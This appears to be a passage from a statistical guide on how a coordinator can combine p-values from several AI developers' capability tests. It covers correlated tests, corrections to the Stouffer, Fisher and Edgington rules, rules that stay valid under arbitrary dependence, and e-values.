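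- *Zero and Tail Treatment Effect Heterogeneity Test for Semicontinuous Biomarkers* (2025) combined two p-values with a fixed positive correlation and found too many false alarms. With only two tests the inflation is limited, since even perfect correlation raises the rate only to 9.3%.
- *Truncated Cauchy Combination Test* (2025) found that Fisher's false-alarm rate was significantly inflated at every level it tried when the tests were correlated.

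*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) studied p-values that compare each new observation with the same reference sample, much as several developers might compare their models with the same group of human experts. It derives a large-sample false-alarm rate for Fisher's rule that has the same form as Stouffer's above, with the normal cutoff divided by √(1 + γ) instead of √(1 + (*N*−1)ρ).

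None of these studies tested Edgington's rule without a correction, so its figures for moderate correlations come only from the approximation described under the first table. A simulation with the coordinator's own number of developers would be easy to run and more reliable.

### Negative dependence

Negative correlation usually makes false alarms rarer. With four developers and a correlation of −0.1 between each pair, the variance of Stouffer's *Z* is 0.7 and the rule's false-alarm rate is 2.5%. The lowest correlation that all the pairs can share is −1/(*N*−1), or −1/3 for four developers. At that correlation, the z-scores always sum to zero, so the rule never rejects.

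In the extreme case for two developers, one p-value is always 1 minus the other. Their z-scores cancel, so Stouffer's *Z* is always 0 and the joint p-value is always 0.5. Edgington's rule also gives 0.5, because the p-values add up to 1. Neither rule ever raises a false alarm at the 5% level. Fisher's rule rejects when *p*(1 − *p*) is at most 0.0087. This happens when *p* is below 0.0088 or above 0.9912, which is about 1.8% of the time. With four developers in two such pairs, independent of each other, Fisher's rule has a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, as in the first table.

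A rule with a low false-alarm rate can still have high power. When two developers' errors cancel exactly, Stouffer's *Z* depends only on the true gains. The rule then always rejects if these gains exceed the margin by a combined total of at least 2.33 standard errors, and never rejects if the total is smaller.

Less extreme cases are harder to analyse. Chi, Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Multiple testing under negative dependence*, discuss *negative association*, which requires that any increasing function of some of the results has a zero or negative covariance with any increasing function of the others. The variance of the sum of such results is never larger than it would be if they were independent. If the z-scores are jointly normal, this keeps Stouffer's false-alarm rate at or below 5%. Without joint normality, a smaller variance does not guarantee that the sum crosses a particular cutoff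 less often. Chi and colleagues cite a stronger result, which compares the whole distribution of the sum with the independent case. With four developers, it implies a limit of about 12% to 13% on the false-alarm rate of all three rules. The more precise error limits they prove apply to a different rule, by R. John Simes.

AI developers' tests could be negatively dependent if a coordinator divided a fixed pool of items among the developers, since an easy item given to one would be unavailable to the others. This is sampling without replacement, which Chi and colleagues give as an example of negative association. They also give the example of tournament scores, where one player's win is another's loss, so benchmarks that rank models by head-to-head contests could have the same effect. Most of the evaluations that AI developers share involve neither a divided pool nor head-to-head contests.

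## Correcting the rules when the correlation can be estimated

If a coordinator knows roughly how strongly the developers' results move together by chance, it can bring the false-alarm rate back to about 5%. Stouffer's rule needs only a larger denominator, Fisher's needs a different chi-squared distribution, and Edgington's needs a short simulation. All three corrections use just the reported p-values and an estimate of the correlation between each pair of z-scores.

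### Correcting Stouffer's rule

Stouffer's rule divides the sum of the z-scores by √*N*, which is the standard deviation of that sum only if the tests are independent. The corrected rule, which Michael Strube proposed in 1985, divides by the actual standard deviation:

*Z* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₙ) / √(sum of all entries of the correlation matrix)

The correlation matrix is a table with a row and a column for each developer. Its *N* diagonal entries are 1, and the rest are the correlations between pairs of developers' z-scores. If every pair has the same correlation ρ, the entries add up to *N* + *N*(*N*−1)ρ.

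In Example A, where four developers report p-values of 0.04, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30, the z-scores add up to 4.59. With ρ = 0.3, the entries of the correlation matrix add up to 7.6, so *Z* = 4.59/2.76 = 1.67 and the joint p-value is 0.048, compared with 0.011 under independence. With ρ = 0.5, the joint p-value is 0.073. If only two of the developers share a benchmark and their z-scores have a correlation of 0.5, the entries add up to 5 and the joint p-value is 0.020.

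With weights, the numerator is the weighted sum of the z-scores, and each entry of the matrix is multiplied by the weights of its two developers before the entries are added up. The best weights also depend on the overlap. *GhostKnockoff inference empowers identification of putative causal variants in genome-wide association studies* (2022), a genetics paper, gives less weight to studies that largely overlap with others. Suppose four developers have equally precise tests and equal true gains, but three of them share a benchmark that gives each pair a correlation of 0.5. The fourth should then get twice the weight of each of the other three. But if every true gain is one standard error above the margin, these weights raise the power only from 45% to 47%.

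The correction restores the false-alarm rate, but correlated tests still provide less information than independent ones. For four such gains, Stouffer's rule has a power of 64% if the tests are independent, 42% if their correlation is 0.3 and 35% if it is 0.5. *Rank-transformed subsampling* (Guo and Shah, 2024) gives a formula which implies that, at a correlation of 0.3, the power could never exceed 57%, however many developers took part.

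Guo and Shah also warn that an estimate of ρ may not be enough, because the z-scores may not be jointly normal. In the earlier example, where the tests are perfectly correlated in 30% of rounds and independent in the rest, the corrected rule would be close to accurate at a nominal level of 5%, with a false-alarm rate of 4.7%. At a nominal level of 0.1%, however, its false-alarm rate would be 0.5%, which is five times too high.

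### The break-even correlation

Because any estimate of ρ will be uncertain, the coordinator should also publish the correlation at which the result stops being significant. For Stouffer's rule with equal weights and a 5% level, this break-even correlation is

ρ* = [(*Z*/1.645)² − 1] / (*N* − 1)

where *Z* is the uncorrected value. In Example A, *Z* is 2.30 and ρ* is about 0.32. The five developers who each reported a p-value of 0.132 have a break-even correlation of 0.33, although their uncorrected joint p-value was only 0.006.

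If the correlations differ between pairs of tests, ρ* applies to their average. A negative ρ* means the result wasn't significant even under independence. A ρ* above 1, which occurs when the average z-score is above 1.645, means the result would be significant at any correlation, provided the z-scores are jointly normal.

Readers can compare their own estimate of ρ with the break-even value. If every pair of developers in Example A shares 60% of its items, ρ is 0.6 times *r*, the correlation between two developers' gains on a shared item. The result is then significant only if *r* is below about 0.53.

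### Brown's correction for Fisher's rule

Correlation leaves the mean of Fisher's statistic *X* at 2*N* but increases its variance. Morton Brown proposed in 1975 to treat *X* as a chi-squared variable multiplied by a constant, and to choose the constant and the degrees of freedom so that the mean and variance are right. Cinar and Viechtbauer (2022), in *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium*, set out the steps:

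1. For each pair of developers, find the covariance between −2 ln *p*ᵢ and −2 ln *p*ⱼ.
2. Add up the covariances over all pairs, double the total and add 4*N*. This is the variance *V* of *X*.
3. Calculate the scale *c* = *V*/(4*N*) and the degrees of freedom *f* = 8*N*²/*V*.
4. The joint p-value is the probability that a chi-squared variable with *f* degrees of freedom is at least *X*/*c*.

The covariance in step 1 has no simple exact formula. James Kost and Michael McDermott calculated it numerically in 2002 for correlations from −0.98 to 0.98, and fitted a curve:

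covariance ≈ 3.263ρ + 0.710ρ² + 0.027ρ³

Zhang and Wu (2020) later derived an exact series in *Accurate p-Value Calculation for Generalized Fisher's Combination Tests Under Dependence*, and its first three coefficients match these to three decimal places. The formula applies to one-sided p-values from jointly normal z-scores. It gives the right answer at both extremes. At ρ = 0, *c* is 1 and *f* is 2*N*, as in the ordinary rule. At ρ = 1, the covariance is 4, so *c* is *N* and *f* is 2, and identical p-values combine to that same p-value.

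In Example A, *X* is 17.25. With ρ = 0.3, the covariance is 1.044 for each of the six pairs, so *V* is 28.5, *c* is 1.78 and *f* is 4.49. The joint p-value is the probability that a chi-squared variable with 4.49 degrees of freedom is at least *X*/*c*, or 9.67, which is 0.063. Without the correction, the p-value was 0.028.

Brown's method is an approximation that becomes less accurate at stricter significance levels. Zhang and Wu simulated it with 10, 20 and 50 p-values under many patterns of correlation. The false-alarm rate was accurate at the 5% level but clearly too high at 0.1%. At 0.00025%, a level geneticists use when they test about 20,000 genes, the rate was at least ten times too high in more than a quarter of the settings. Their improved method also accounts for how lopsided the distribution of *X* is (its skewness) and how heavy its tails are (its kurtosis). It stayed accurate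 at every level they tried. A coordinator working at the 5% level can use Brown's method, but one working at 0.1% should use the improved version.

Cinar and Viechtbauer tested the corrections on genetic data from 102 people. They simulated a trait unrelated to any gene, then combined the p-values within each of 30,910 genes. Brown's method had an average false-alarm rate of about 5%, and its rate varied least from gene to gene. The corrected Stouffer rule gave slightly too many false alarms, probably because the study used two-sided p-values, which don't convert back into jointly normal z-scores. A popular shortcut, which replaces the number of tests with an estimated "effective number" of independent ones, did not bring the false-alarm rate of either rule close enough to 5%.

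### Calibrating Edgington's rule by simulation

No standard formula corrects Edgington's rule, but a coordinator can simulate the distribution of the sum of the p-values. Cinar and Viechtbauer describe the procedure for other rules, and Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Combination Framework for Dependent Tests*, give a general theory that covers any continuous rule whose result moves in one direction with each p-value. For Edgington's rule, the steps are:

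1. Draw 100,000 sets of *N* jointly normal z-scores with mean 0, variance 1 and the estimated correlations.
2. Convert every z-score into a one-sided p-value and add up the p-values in each set.
3. Count the sets whose sum is at or below the sum that the developers reported. Add 1 to this count and divide by 100,001 to get the joint p-value.

With 100,000 sets, a joint p-value near 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.0007. The coordinator can check whether the conclusion depends on the normal distribution in step 1 by replacing it with one that has heavier tails.

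The table compares the corrected rules on Example A. Edgington's figures for correlated tests come from an approximation to the simulated distribution.

| Correlation | Fisher | Stouffer | Edgington |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| 0.3 | 0.063 | 0.048 | about 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.073 | about 0.06 |
| Break-even | 0.18 | 0.32 | about 0.4 |

The correction raises Edgington's joint p-value by the largest proportion, but that p-value is still the lowest of the three at each correlation shown. In Example B, only Fisher's rule gave a significant result under independence, and with Brown's correction that result stops being significant at a correlation of about 0.12.

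### Estimating the correlation without the private results

**From the items the developers share.** Geneticists face the same problem when two studies include some of the same people. Danyu Lin and Patrick Sullivan worked out the resulting correlation in 2009 for studies that compare patients with healthy controls. LeBlanc, Zuber and colleagues (2018), in *A correction for sample overlap in genome-wide association studies*, extended their work to measured traits such as height:

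correlation = (people in both studies) / √(*n*₁*n*₂) × correlation between the two traits

This is the item-overlap formula from earlier, with people in place of items and traits in place of gains. LeBlanc and colleagues simulated pairs of studies with no real genetic effects. Shared participants produced an average of 245 false discoveries among 100,000 genetic variants. Correcting the test statistics with the formula removed all of them.

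Developers' results can also be correlated because they compare their models with the same human experts, just as genetic studies can be correlated because they share controls. In *PASTRY*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2024) considered five studies that each had 3,000 patients of their own but shared the same 3,000 controls. Lin and Sullivan's formula gives a correlation of 0.5 between any two of these studies. Similarly, if several developers use one expert threshold that is as uncertain as each model's score, and include that uncertainty in their standard errors, the threshold alone gives their z-scores a correlation of 0.5. The coordinator must add this to any correlation from shared items.

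The overlap formula requires the coordinator to know which items each developer used. The coordinator should collect lists of these items in advance, because reconstructing them later can be very hard. *A resource of “bottom-line” variant associations for 1,281 complex traits* (Nguyen, Büyükgöl and colleagues, 2026) found it impractical to work out from publications which genetic studies overlapped. One study alone had combined more than 280 groups of participants.

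Nguyen and colleagues used software that estimates the overlap between studies from the studies' own statistics. They reported 270,492 associations when they combined the studies without a correction and 45,272 with one. When they checked the uncorrected associations against large studies they had set aside, only 27% were confirmed.

AI developers report too few results to estimate the correlation this way. A genetic study tests a huge number of variants, most of which have little or no effect, so the correlation between two studies' results mostly reflects correlation between their chance errors. A developer might report one p-value per release. After ten rounds, an observed correlation of 0.3 between two developers would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.8. Real capability gains that happened at the same time would also raise the observed correlation.

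The overlap formula still requires *r*. Anyone could estimate it from public item-by-item scores for two successive models from each company, but for dangerous-capability tests these scores are mostly private. An outside evaluator that has tested several developers' models is a better source. AISI could estimate *r* from its hacking tasks, as described earlier, and would have to disclose only the correlation.

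The estimate of *r* improves slowly as items are added. With 226 items, as on FrontierCyber, an observed *r* of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.40 to 0.59. The estimate would also come from older models, and *r* may change from one generation to the next. The evaluator should use as many attempts per item as the developers do.

When *Genetic association study of childhood aggression across raters, instruments, and age* (2021) had too little data to estimate the correlations between its results directly, it calculated them from the known overlap and the correlation between the traits. A coordinator of AI tests would have much the same problem.

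### How errors in the estimate affect the result

In Example A, changing ρ from 0.3 to 0.2 lowers Stouffer's joint p-value from 0.048 to 0.035, and changing it to 0.4 raises the p-value to 0.061. An error of 0.1 in ρ can therefore reverse the decision.

The next table shows the false-alarm rate of Stouffer's rule when the coordinator corrects for a correlation of 0.3 but the true correlation is different.

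| True correlation | 4 developers | 10 developers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| 0.3 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.4 | 6.3% | 7.0% |
| 0.5 | 7.6% | 8.9% |

A rough correction is still much better than none. At a true correlation of 0.5, the uncorrected rates were 14.9% and 24.2%.

Errors in the correlations matter more when there are more developers, because they add up over the whole correlation matrix. Kim, Jang and colleagues found the same effect on power. In one simulation, an error of 0.1 in the correlation changed the power by 5 percentage points with two studies and by 18 with ten. Independent errors in different pairs partly cancel, but a coordinator that uses one value of *r* for every pair will make all its errors in the same direction.

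Kim, Jang and colleagues also showed that the correlation can change when an effect is real. Lin and Sullivan's formula assumes no effect. In the five-study example, the true correlation was 0.57 for some variants that raised the risk of disease and 0.46 for some that lowered it. The formula still holds for false alarms, which by definition occur when there is no effect, but the change in correlation gave the test 80% power in one direction and 56% in the other. For capability tests, the highest false-alarm rate depends on the correlation when the gains equal the margin.

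The coordinator can allow for uncertainty about ρ by using an upper limit instead of the best estimate. Suppose the true correlation exceeds this limit with a probability of at most 1%, and the coordinator rejects the global null only if the joint p-value calculated at the limit is at most 0.04. A false alarm then requires either that the limit is too low or that the test results are extreme by chance, so its probability is at most 1% + 4% = 5%, provided the z-scores are jointly normal.

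In Example A, suppose *r* is estimated at 0.5 from 226 items, and every pair of developers shares 60% of its items. The best estimate of ρ is 0.3, but its upper limit is 0.36. The joint p-value at that limit is 0.056, so the coordinator would not reject the global null. The limit covers only the sampling error in *r*, so the coordinator should raise it if the estimate comes from older models or different tasks.

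### Giving each developer separate items

A neutral party could avoid the correlation from shared test items by holding a pool of items and giving each developer a separate set, drawn at random. Geneticists sometimes consider the equivalent, dividing the people who appear in more than one study among the studies. Kim, Jang and colleagues call this the simplest solution but note that it is usually impractical because the studies are already finished. A coordinator of AI tests could arrange the split before testing begins.

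The neutral party should give each group of related items, such as challenges that involve the same browser engine, to a single developer, or the tests would be correlated again. It should also give each developer the same mix of difficulty levels.

Whether this increases power depends on what limits the testing. Suppose there are four developers, *r* is 0.5, and each developer's true gain is one standard error above the margin on a 120-item test.

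- **If testing is expensive** and each developer can afford only 120 items, separate sets are much better. Stouffer's rule has 64% power with separate sets, compared with 35% if all four developers use the same 120 items and the coordinator corrects for the correlation.
- **If items are scarce** and only 480 exist, sharing is better. Separate sets of 120 again give 64% power. If every developer uses all 480 items, each standard error is halved and the corrected rule has 81% power. Even a cautious coordinator that assumed an *r* of 0.8 would have 73%.

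When items are scarce, the argument for separate sets is therefore that they make the combined test more reliable, because the coordinator doesn't need to estimate *r* or assume that the z-scores are jointly normal. All three rules work in their original form. But each developer's own test has less power, 26% on 120 items compared with 64% on 480.

Using separate test items does not correct a shared flaw in the elicitation pipeline. If all four developers use the same lenient grader, it can raise every new model's score regardless of which items each developer receives. The developers would still need to rerun their old models, use control tasks and regrade a sample of answers.

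## Rules that hold when the correlation is unknown

A coordinator that can't estimate the correlation between developers' tests can still use rules that keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, however the tests are related. These rules have less power. They usually detect one strong signal but mostly miss agreement among weak ones. In Example B, where one developer reports a p-value of 0.002, the simplest safe rule gives a joint p-value of 0.008. In Example A, where the four p-values range from 0.04 to 0.30, the same rule gives 0.16.

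### Four rules that assume nothing

**Bonferroni's rule** multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of developers, *N*. The result is at or below 0.05 only if some developer's p-value is at or below 0.05/*N*. Each developer has at most a 0.05/*N* probability of reporting such a value by chance, so the probability that at least one of them does is at most the sum of these, 5%, however the tests are correlated. The coordinator can also divide the 5% unequally if it does so in advance. If the developer with the p-value of 0.04 in Example A had the largest benchmark and received half of the 5%, the joint p-value would be 0.04/0.5, or 0.08.

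**Twice the average** p-value is the counterpart of Edgington's rule that holds however the tests are correlated. If a rule raises false alarms with probability *a*, the average p-value during those false alarms is at least *a*/2, by the worst-case argument given for Edgington's rule. A rule that rejects only when the average is at most 0.025 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

**The geometric mean times *e*** (about 2.718) is the safe counterpart of Fisher's rule, which depends only on the product of the p-values. The same argument works with logarithms. The average of ln *p* for *p* between 0 and *a* is ln *a* − 1, so during false alarms the geometric mean is typically no lower than *a*/*e*. For four developers, the exact multiplier is 2.658.

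**Rüger's rule** multiplies the *k*th smallest p-value by *N*/*k*, where the coordinator fixes *k* in advance. It rejects at the 5% level when at least *k* developers have p-values at or below 0.05*k*/*N*. Under the global null, the expected number of such developers is at most 0.05*k*, whatever the correlation. The rule therefore rejects at most 5% of the time, because rejecting more often would push the expected number above 0.05*k*. Bonferroni's rule is the case *k* = 1.

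| Rule for four developers | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni: 4 × smallest | 0.16 | 0.008 |
| Rüger with *k* = 2: 2 × second smallest | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Twice the average | 0.295 | 0.75 |
| 2.658 × geometric mean | 0.31 | 0.33 |

The safe versions of Fisher's and Edgington's rules are much stricter than the originals. Fisher's rule for independent tests rejects when the geometric mean of the p-values is at most 0.144, while the safe version requires at most 0.019. Edgington's rule rejects when their average is at most 0.262, while the safe version requires at most 0.025.

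### Why agreement stops counting

A short argument shows that no cleverer formula would rescue Example A:

1. A rule that is valid under arbitrary dependence must be valid when the tests are perfectly correlated, so that all developers report the same p-value *p*.
2. In that case the joint p-value can't be lower than *p*. Otherwise, low joint p-values would occur too often.
3. Raising an input never lowers the joint p-value. So if the smallest of several different p-values is *p*, the joint p-value is at least what the rule would give if all of them were *p*.

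If a rule is valid under perfect correlation, doesn't use random numbers and never gives a lower result when an input rises, its joint p-value is never lower than the smallest individual p-value. In Example A, no such rule could give a joint p-value below 0.04. With such a rule, the five developers who each had a p-value of 0.132 could never get a joint p-value below 0.132, although Stouffer's rule gave 0.006 under independence.

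Partial knowledge of the correlation can help. Vovk and Wang point out that p-values can be merged in layers, since the output of a valid rule is itself a p-value. Suppose two developers with p-values of 0.04 and 0.10 share one benchmark, two others with 0.15 and 0.30 share another, and the two pairs are independent. Bonferroni's rule gives 0.08 for the first pair and 0.30 for the second. Stouffer's rule can then combine these into 0.086, whereas Bonferroni's rule applied to all four p-values gives 0.16. The coordinator would need to know which developers share items, but not how strongly their results are correlated.

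### Why the factor of 2 can't be lowered

A simple arrangement of two tests shows why the average must be doubled. Suppose that 5% of the time one developer reports a random number *U* between 0 and 0.05 and the other reports 0.05 − *U*. The rest of the time, both report the same random number between 0.05 and 1. Each p-value is valid, yet the average is exactly 0.025 in 5% of cases. Multiplying the average by 1.9 instead of 2 would give a joint p-value of 0.0475 in those cases, but a valid p-value can be that low at most 4.75% of the time.

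Assuming that the developers are interchangeable doesn't help. P-values are *exchangeable* if relabelling the developers leaves all the joint probabilities unchanged, and the two p-values above are already exchangeable. Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, show that any symmetric rule (one that ignores the order of the p-values) that is valid for exchangeable p-values is valid under arbitrary dependence. This is because shuffling any set of p-values at random makes them exchangeable, and a symmetric rule gives the same answer before and after the shuffle.

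Rules that use the order of the p-values can give a lower combined p-value. Ramdas and Manole (2023), in *Randomized and exchangeable improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's inequalities*, prove an inequality that lets the coordinator shuffle the developers, average the first p-value, the first two, the first three and so on, and double the lowest average. The result is never higher than twice the overall average. In Example A it lies between 0.08 and 0.295, depending on the order. In Example B it is 0.004 if the strong result comes first, which has a one in four chance, and at least 0.40 otherwise. *Valid and efficient possibilistic fusion* (2026) uses similar order-dependent rules, with factors of 2 for the average and *e* for the geometric mean, and finds them at least as efficient as the rules for arbitrary dependence.

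A second inequality of Ramdas and Manole's implies that the coordinator can draw a random number *U* between 0 and 1 and multiply the average p-value by 2/(2 − *U*), a factor between 1 and 2. In Example A, the joint p-value would then be between 0.15 and 0.295.

Both methods make the decision depend partly on luck, which would be hard to defend when the question is whether an AI model has become dangerous. A coordinator that used either one should take the order or the random number from a public source that nobody can rerun, such as a scheduled lottery draw. Otherwise the coordinator could keep drawing until it got the answer it wanted.

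### Simes's rule for positively dependent tests

Simes's rule calculates Rüger's result for every *k* and takes the lowest. With four developers and a 5% level, it rejects the global null if any of these conditions holds:

- the smallest p-value is at most 0.0125
- the two smallest are at most 0.025
- the three smallest are at most 0.0375
- all four are at most 0.05

It is never less powerful than Bonferroni's rule. It gives the same results as Bonferroni's rule in both examples, 0.16 and 0.008, because the smallest p-value determines the result. If all four developers reported 0.04, it would give 0.04, while Bonferroni's rule would give 0.16.

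Simes's false-alarm rate is exactly 5% if the tests are independent or perfectly correlated, even though choosing the best *k* after seeing the results would normally inflate it. The rate is at most 5% under *positive regression dependence*, which roughly means that learning one developer's p-value is low never makes high p-values from the others more likely. One-sided p-values from jointly normal z-scores have this property exactly when no correlation is negative.

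This assumption is fairly reasonable for AI developers' tests, since shared benchmarks tend to move their results in the same direction. The coordinator doesn't need to know how large the correlations are, and they can change from round to round. In the earlier example, where the tests are perfectly correlated in 30% of rounds and independent in the rest, the corrected Stouffer rule had a false-alarm rate of 0.5% at a nominal level of 0.1%. Simes's rule would have a rate of exactly 0.1%, because its false-alarm rate equals the nominal level in both kinds of round.

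Chi and colleagues proved that under negative dependence, the false-alarm rate of Simes's rule is at most 1.26 times the nominal level, for levels up to 10%. For four developers at the 5% level, their more detailed formula limits the rate to 5.4%. The proof requires only a weak form of negative dependence: the probability that several p-values all fall below a common threshold must be no higher than under independence. For jointly normal z-scores with a mixture of positive and negative correlations, Chi and colleagues show that Simes's rule is accurate as the level approaches zero, but they describe finding a useful limit at 5% as an open problem.

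If the tests can depend on one another in any way, Simes's false-alarm rate with four developers can reach 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 2.08 times the nominal level, or 10.4% instead of 5%. Gerhard Hommel's correction multiplies the joint p-value by 2.08, which keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the nominal level under any dependence. The correction would raise the joint p-value from 0.16 to 0.33 in Example A and from 0.008 to 0.017 in Example B.

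### The Cauchy rule and other heavy-tailed rules

The Cauchy rule converts each p-value into a score, tan[π(0.5 − *p*)], and averages the scores:

*T* = average of tan[π(0.5 − *pᵢ*)]

joint p-value = 0.5 − arctan(*T*)/π

A p-value of 0.5 has a score of 0, a p-value of 0.04 has a score of 7.9 and a p-value of 0.002 has a score of 159. If a p-value is uniform between 0 and 1, its score follows the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that it has no mean. The average of several Cauchy variables has the same distribution as each one alone if the variables are independent or all equal. The rule is therefore exact in both cases, as is Simes's rule. Chen and colleagues proved that no other rule has this property in two broad families, one based on averages of transformed p-values and the other on ranked p-values.

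In Example A the average score is 3.42 and the joint p-value is 0.09. In Example B they are 39.8 and 0.008.

Between the two extremes, the rule relies on the scores' heavy tails. A very high average almost always comes from one enormous score. If the z-scores are jointly normal and not perfectly correlated, two enormous scores rarely occur together, so correlation hardly changes the probability of a very high average. This is guaranteed only as the significance level approaches zero.

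Gui and colleagues found that, for normal z-scores, the Cauchy rule and its relatives become equivalent to Bonferroni's rule in that same limit, so they have no advantage where their validity is proved. In Example B, for instance, the Cauchy and Bonferroni rules both give 0.008. In simulations with statistics from a multivariate t-distribution, which tend to be extreme together, the heavy-tailed rules kept a clear advantage over Bonferroni's at very strict levels, but no theorem guarantees their validity there.

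The Cauchy rule also performs badly when a result is far below the margin, because a p-value near 1 has a large negative score. In the earlier example, three developers report 0.01 and a fourth reports 0.994. The fourth score is −53, which raises the joint p-value from 0.010 to 0.030. Simes's rule gives 0.013 for the same four results.

The harmonic mean avoids this problem because it divides the number of p-values by the sum of their reciprocals, which are all positive. Chen and colleagues showed that it gives almost the same result as the Cauchy rule when at least one p-value is very small and none is close to 1. Without adjustment, it gives 0.089 in Example A and 0.0079 in Example B, but using it directly as a p-value causes too many false alarms even when the tests are independent. For four developers, Vovk and Wang's formula multiplies it by about 3.22, which makes it safe under any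 kind of dependence and gives 0.29 in Example A and 0.025 in Example B.

### How accurate the heavy-tailed rules are at 5%

Two papers from 2026 tested these rules at ordinary levels. Yang and Xue simulated 400 yes-or-no outcomes for each of 100 tests, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two tests on the same outcome. This resembles 100 models answering the same 400 benchmark questions. The false-alarm rates were:

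| Nominal level | Cauchy | Harmonic mean, unadjusted | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 31% |
| 1% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 0.12% | 0.12% | 21% |

The Cauchy rule was far more accurate than Fisher's, but at the 5% level it still raised nearly twice as many false alarms as it should. With 800 tests, its false-alarm rate rose to 10.5%. In a version with 400 tests, the rate rose from 4.9% with no correlation to 9.7% at a correlation of 0.4, then fell to 7.0% at 0.8. This pattern makes sense because the rule is exact when the correlation is 0 or 1.

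*Fixed-Level Calibration of the Cauchy Combination Test* (Ota, 2026) explains why the Cauchy rule gives too many false alarms when all the tests share one random factor. When that factor is positive, every z-score shifts up slightly, and with thousands of tests even a slight shift adds many extreme scores. If the correlation stays at a tiny positive value while the number of tests, *N*, grows without limit, the false-alarm rate approaches 50%, because the rule rejects almost every time the shared factor is positive. The 5% level remains accurate only if the correlation shrinks faster than 1/(ln *N*)³. In Ota's simulations with 20,000 tests, a correlation of about 0.1 was enough to push the rate above 15%.

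Ota's correction keeps the statistic and raises the cutoff, which brought the simulated rate down to 7.5% or less. It needs an estimate of the correlation, which Ota gets from the spread of the z-scores. A smaller spread gives a higher estimate. Four z-scores are far too few for this. The method would estimate a correlation of 0.74 for Example A and 0 for Example B.

Neither paper tested combinations of only a few p-values. The errors grew with the number of tests, so they are probably smaller for four developers, but a coordinator should simulate its own case before relying on the Cauchy rule at 5%. Chen and colleagues' formula for arbitrary dependence gives a worst possible error rate of about 16% for four developers.

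### What the safety costs in power

The next table shows each rule's actual false-alarm rate with four developers at a nominal level of 5%. A rate far below 5% means the rule is stricter than it needs to be in that situation, which reduces its power.

| Rule | Independent tests | Perfect correlation | Worst possible dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 4.9% | 1.25% | 5% |
| Rüger, *k* = 2 | 0.36% | 2.5% | 5% |
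| 2.658 × geometric mean | 0.01% | 1.9% | 5% |
| Twice the average | 0.0004% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Simes | 5% | 5% | 10.4% |
| Cauchy | 5% | 5% | 16% |

If the tests turn out to be nearly independent, Bonferroni's rule is barely stricter than it needs to be, but the safe versions of Fisher's and Edgington's rules reject almost nothing. The gap widens with more tests. For 50 tests at the 1% level, Chen and colleagues calculated that making the geometric mean safe under arbitrary dependence requires a cutoff 70 times stricter than under independence. The ratio is 4.5 for Simes's rule and 1.005 for Bonferroni's.

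The power lost by guarding against unknown correlation depends on how the signal is spread across developers. If one of four independent developers is 4 standard errors above the margin and the others are exactly at it, Bonferroni's rule has 96% power, compared with 92% for Fisher's and 64% for Stouffer's. If two developers are each 2 standard errors above the margin and the other two are at it, the figures are 65%, 75% and 64%. If all four are 1 standard error above, they are 36%, 60% and 64%. In that last case, Simes's rule has 38% power, and twice the average has at most 2% because it requires all four p-values to be below 0.1.

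Stouffer's rule has a smaller advantage over Bonferroni's when the tests are correlated. With all four gains 1 standard error above the margin and a correlation of 0.3, the corrected Stouffer rule has 42% power and Bonferroni's rule has 31%. At a correlation of 0.5, the figures are 35% and 27%. A good estimate of the correlation therefore adds roughly 10 percentage points of power in these cases.

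*MATCH* (2026) compared several of these rules on 20 dependent p-values from repeated analyses of the same data. The Cauchy rule had the most power overall, followed by the Bonferroni-type minimum and then the harmonic mean. However, the Cauchy rule has a weaker guarantee than the Bonferroni-type minimum, which is valid under arbitrary dependence.

### Using e-values instead

An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the payout from a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis at fair or worse odds. A large payout is evidence that the null hypothesis is false. By Markov's inequality, the probability of an e-value of 20 or more is at most 1/20 under the null hypothesis, so rejecting at 20 gives a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. The reciprocal of an e-value is therefore a valid p-value.

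Developers could keep reporting p-values, and the coordinator could convert them to e-values with a *calibrator*. Vovk and Wang (2020), in *E-values*, show that a calibrator can be any nonnegative function that never rises as *p* rises and whose average over *p* from 0 to 1 is at most 1. One simple family is κ*p*^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.5, the e-value is 1/(2√*p*), so a p-value of 0.04 becomes an e-value of 2.5, and a p-value of 0.002 becomes 11.2. The coordinator must choose κ before seeing the results, because picking the κ that gives the largest value afterwards would turn 0.002 into 29.6, which is not a valid e-value.

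**Averaging** e-values works under arbitrary dependence because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. Vovk and Wang proved that no other symmetric rule valid under arbitrary dependence gives a larger combined e-value when that value exceeds 1. The average e-value is 1.57 in Example A and 3.33 in Example B, both far below 20. These convert to p-values of 0.64 and 0.30.

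Much of that loss comes from the general-purpose calibrator. Vovk and Wang note that e-values often appear in statistics as likelihood ratios, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A coordinator that expects a jump to put one developer about 3 standard errors above the margin can use the likelihood ratio for that signal, *e*^(3*z* − 4.5), where *z* is the developer's z-score. The average in Example B then rises to 15.6. In Example A it falls to 0.74, because this calibrator is designed for one strong signal and Example A has four weak ones.

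The rules at the start of this section also average e-values, using calibrators designed for a single significance level. For Bonferroni's rule at 5% with four developers, the calibrator converts any p-value at or below 0.0125 to an e-value of 80 and any other p-value to 0. One p-value that low brings the average of the four e-values to at least 20.

**Multiplying** e-values gives stronger evidence but requires more assumptions. It is valid if the tests are independent, because the expected value of the product then equals the product of the expected values. With κ = 0.5, the product is 4.7 in Example A and 4.0 in Example B. Chi and colleagues showed that multiplying is also valid for e-values calibrated from negatively dependent p-values, meaning p-values that are no more likely to be low together than independent ones.

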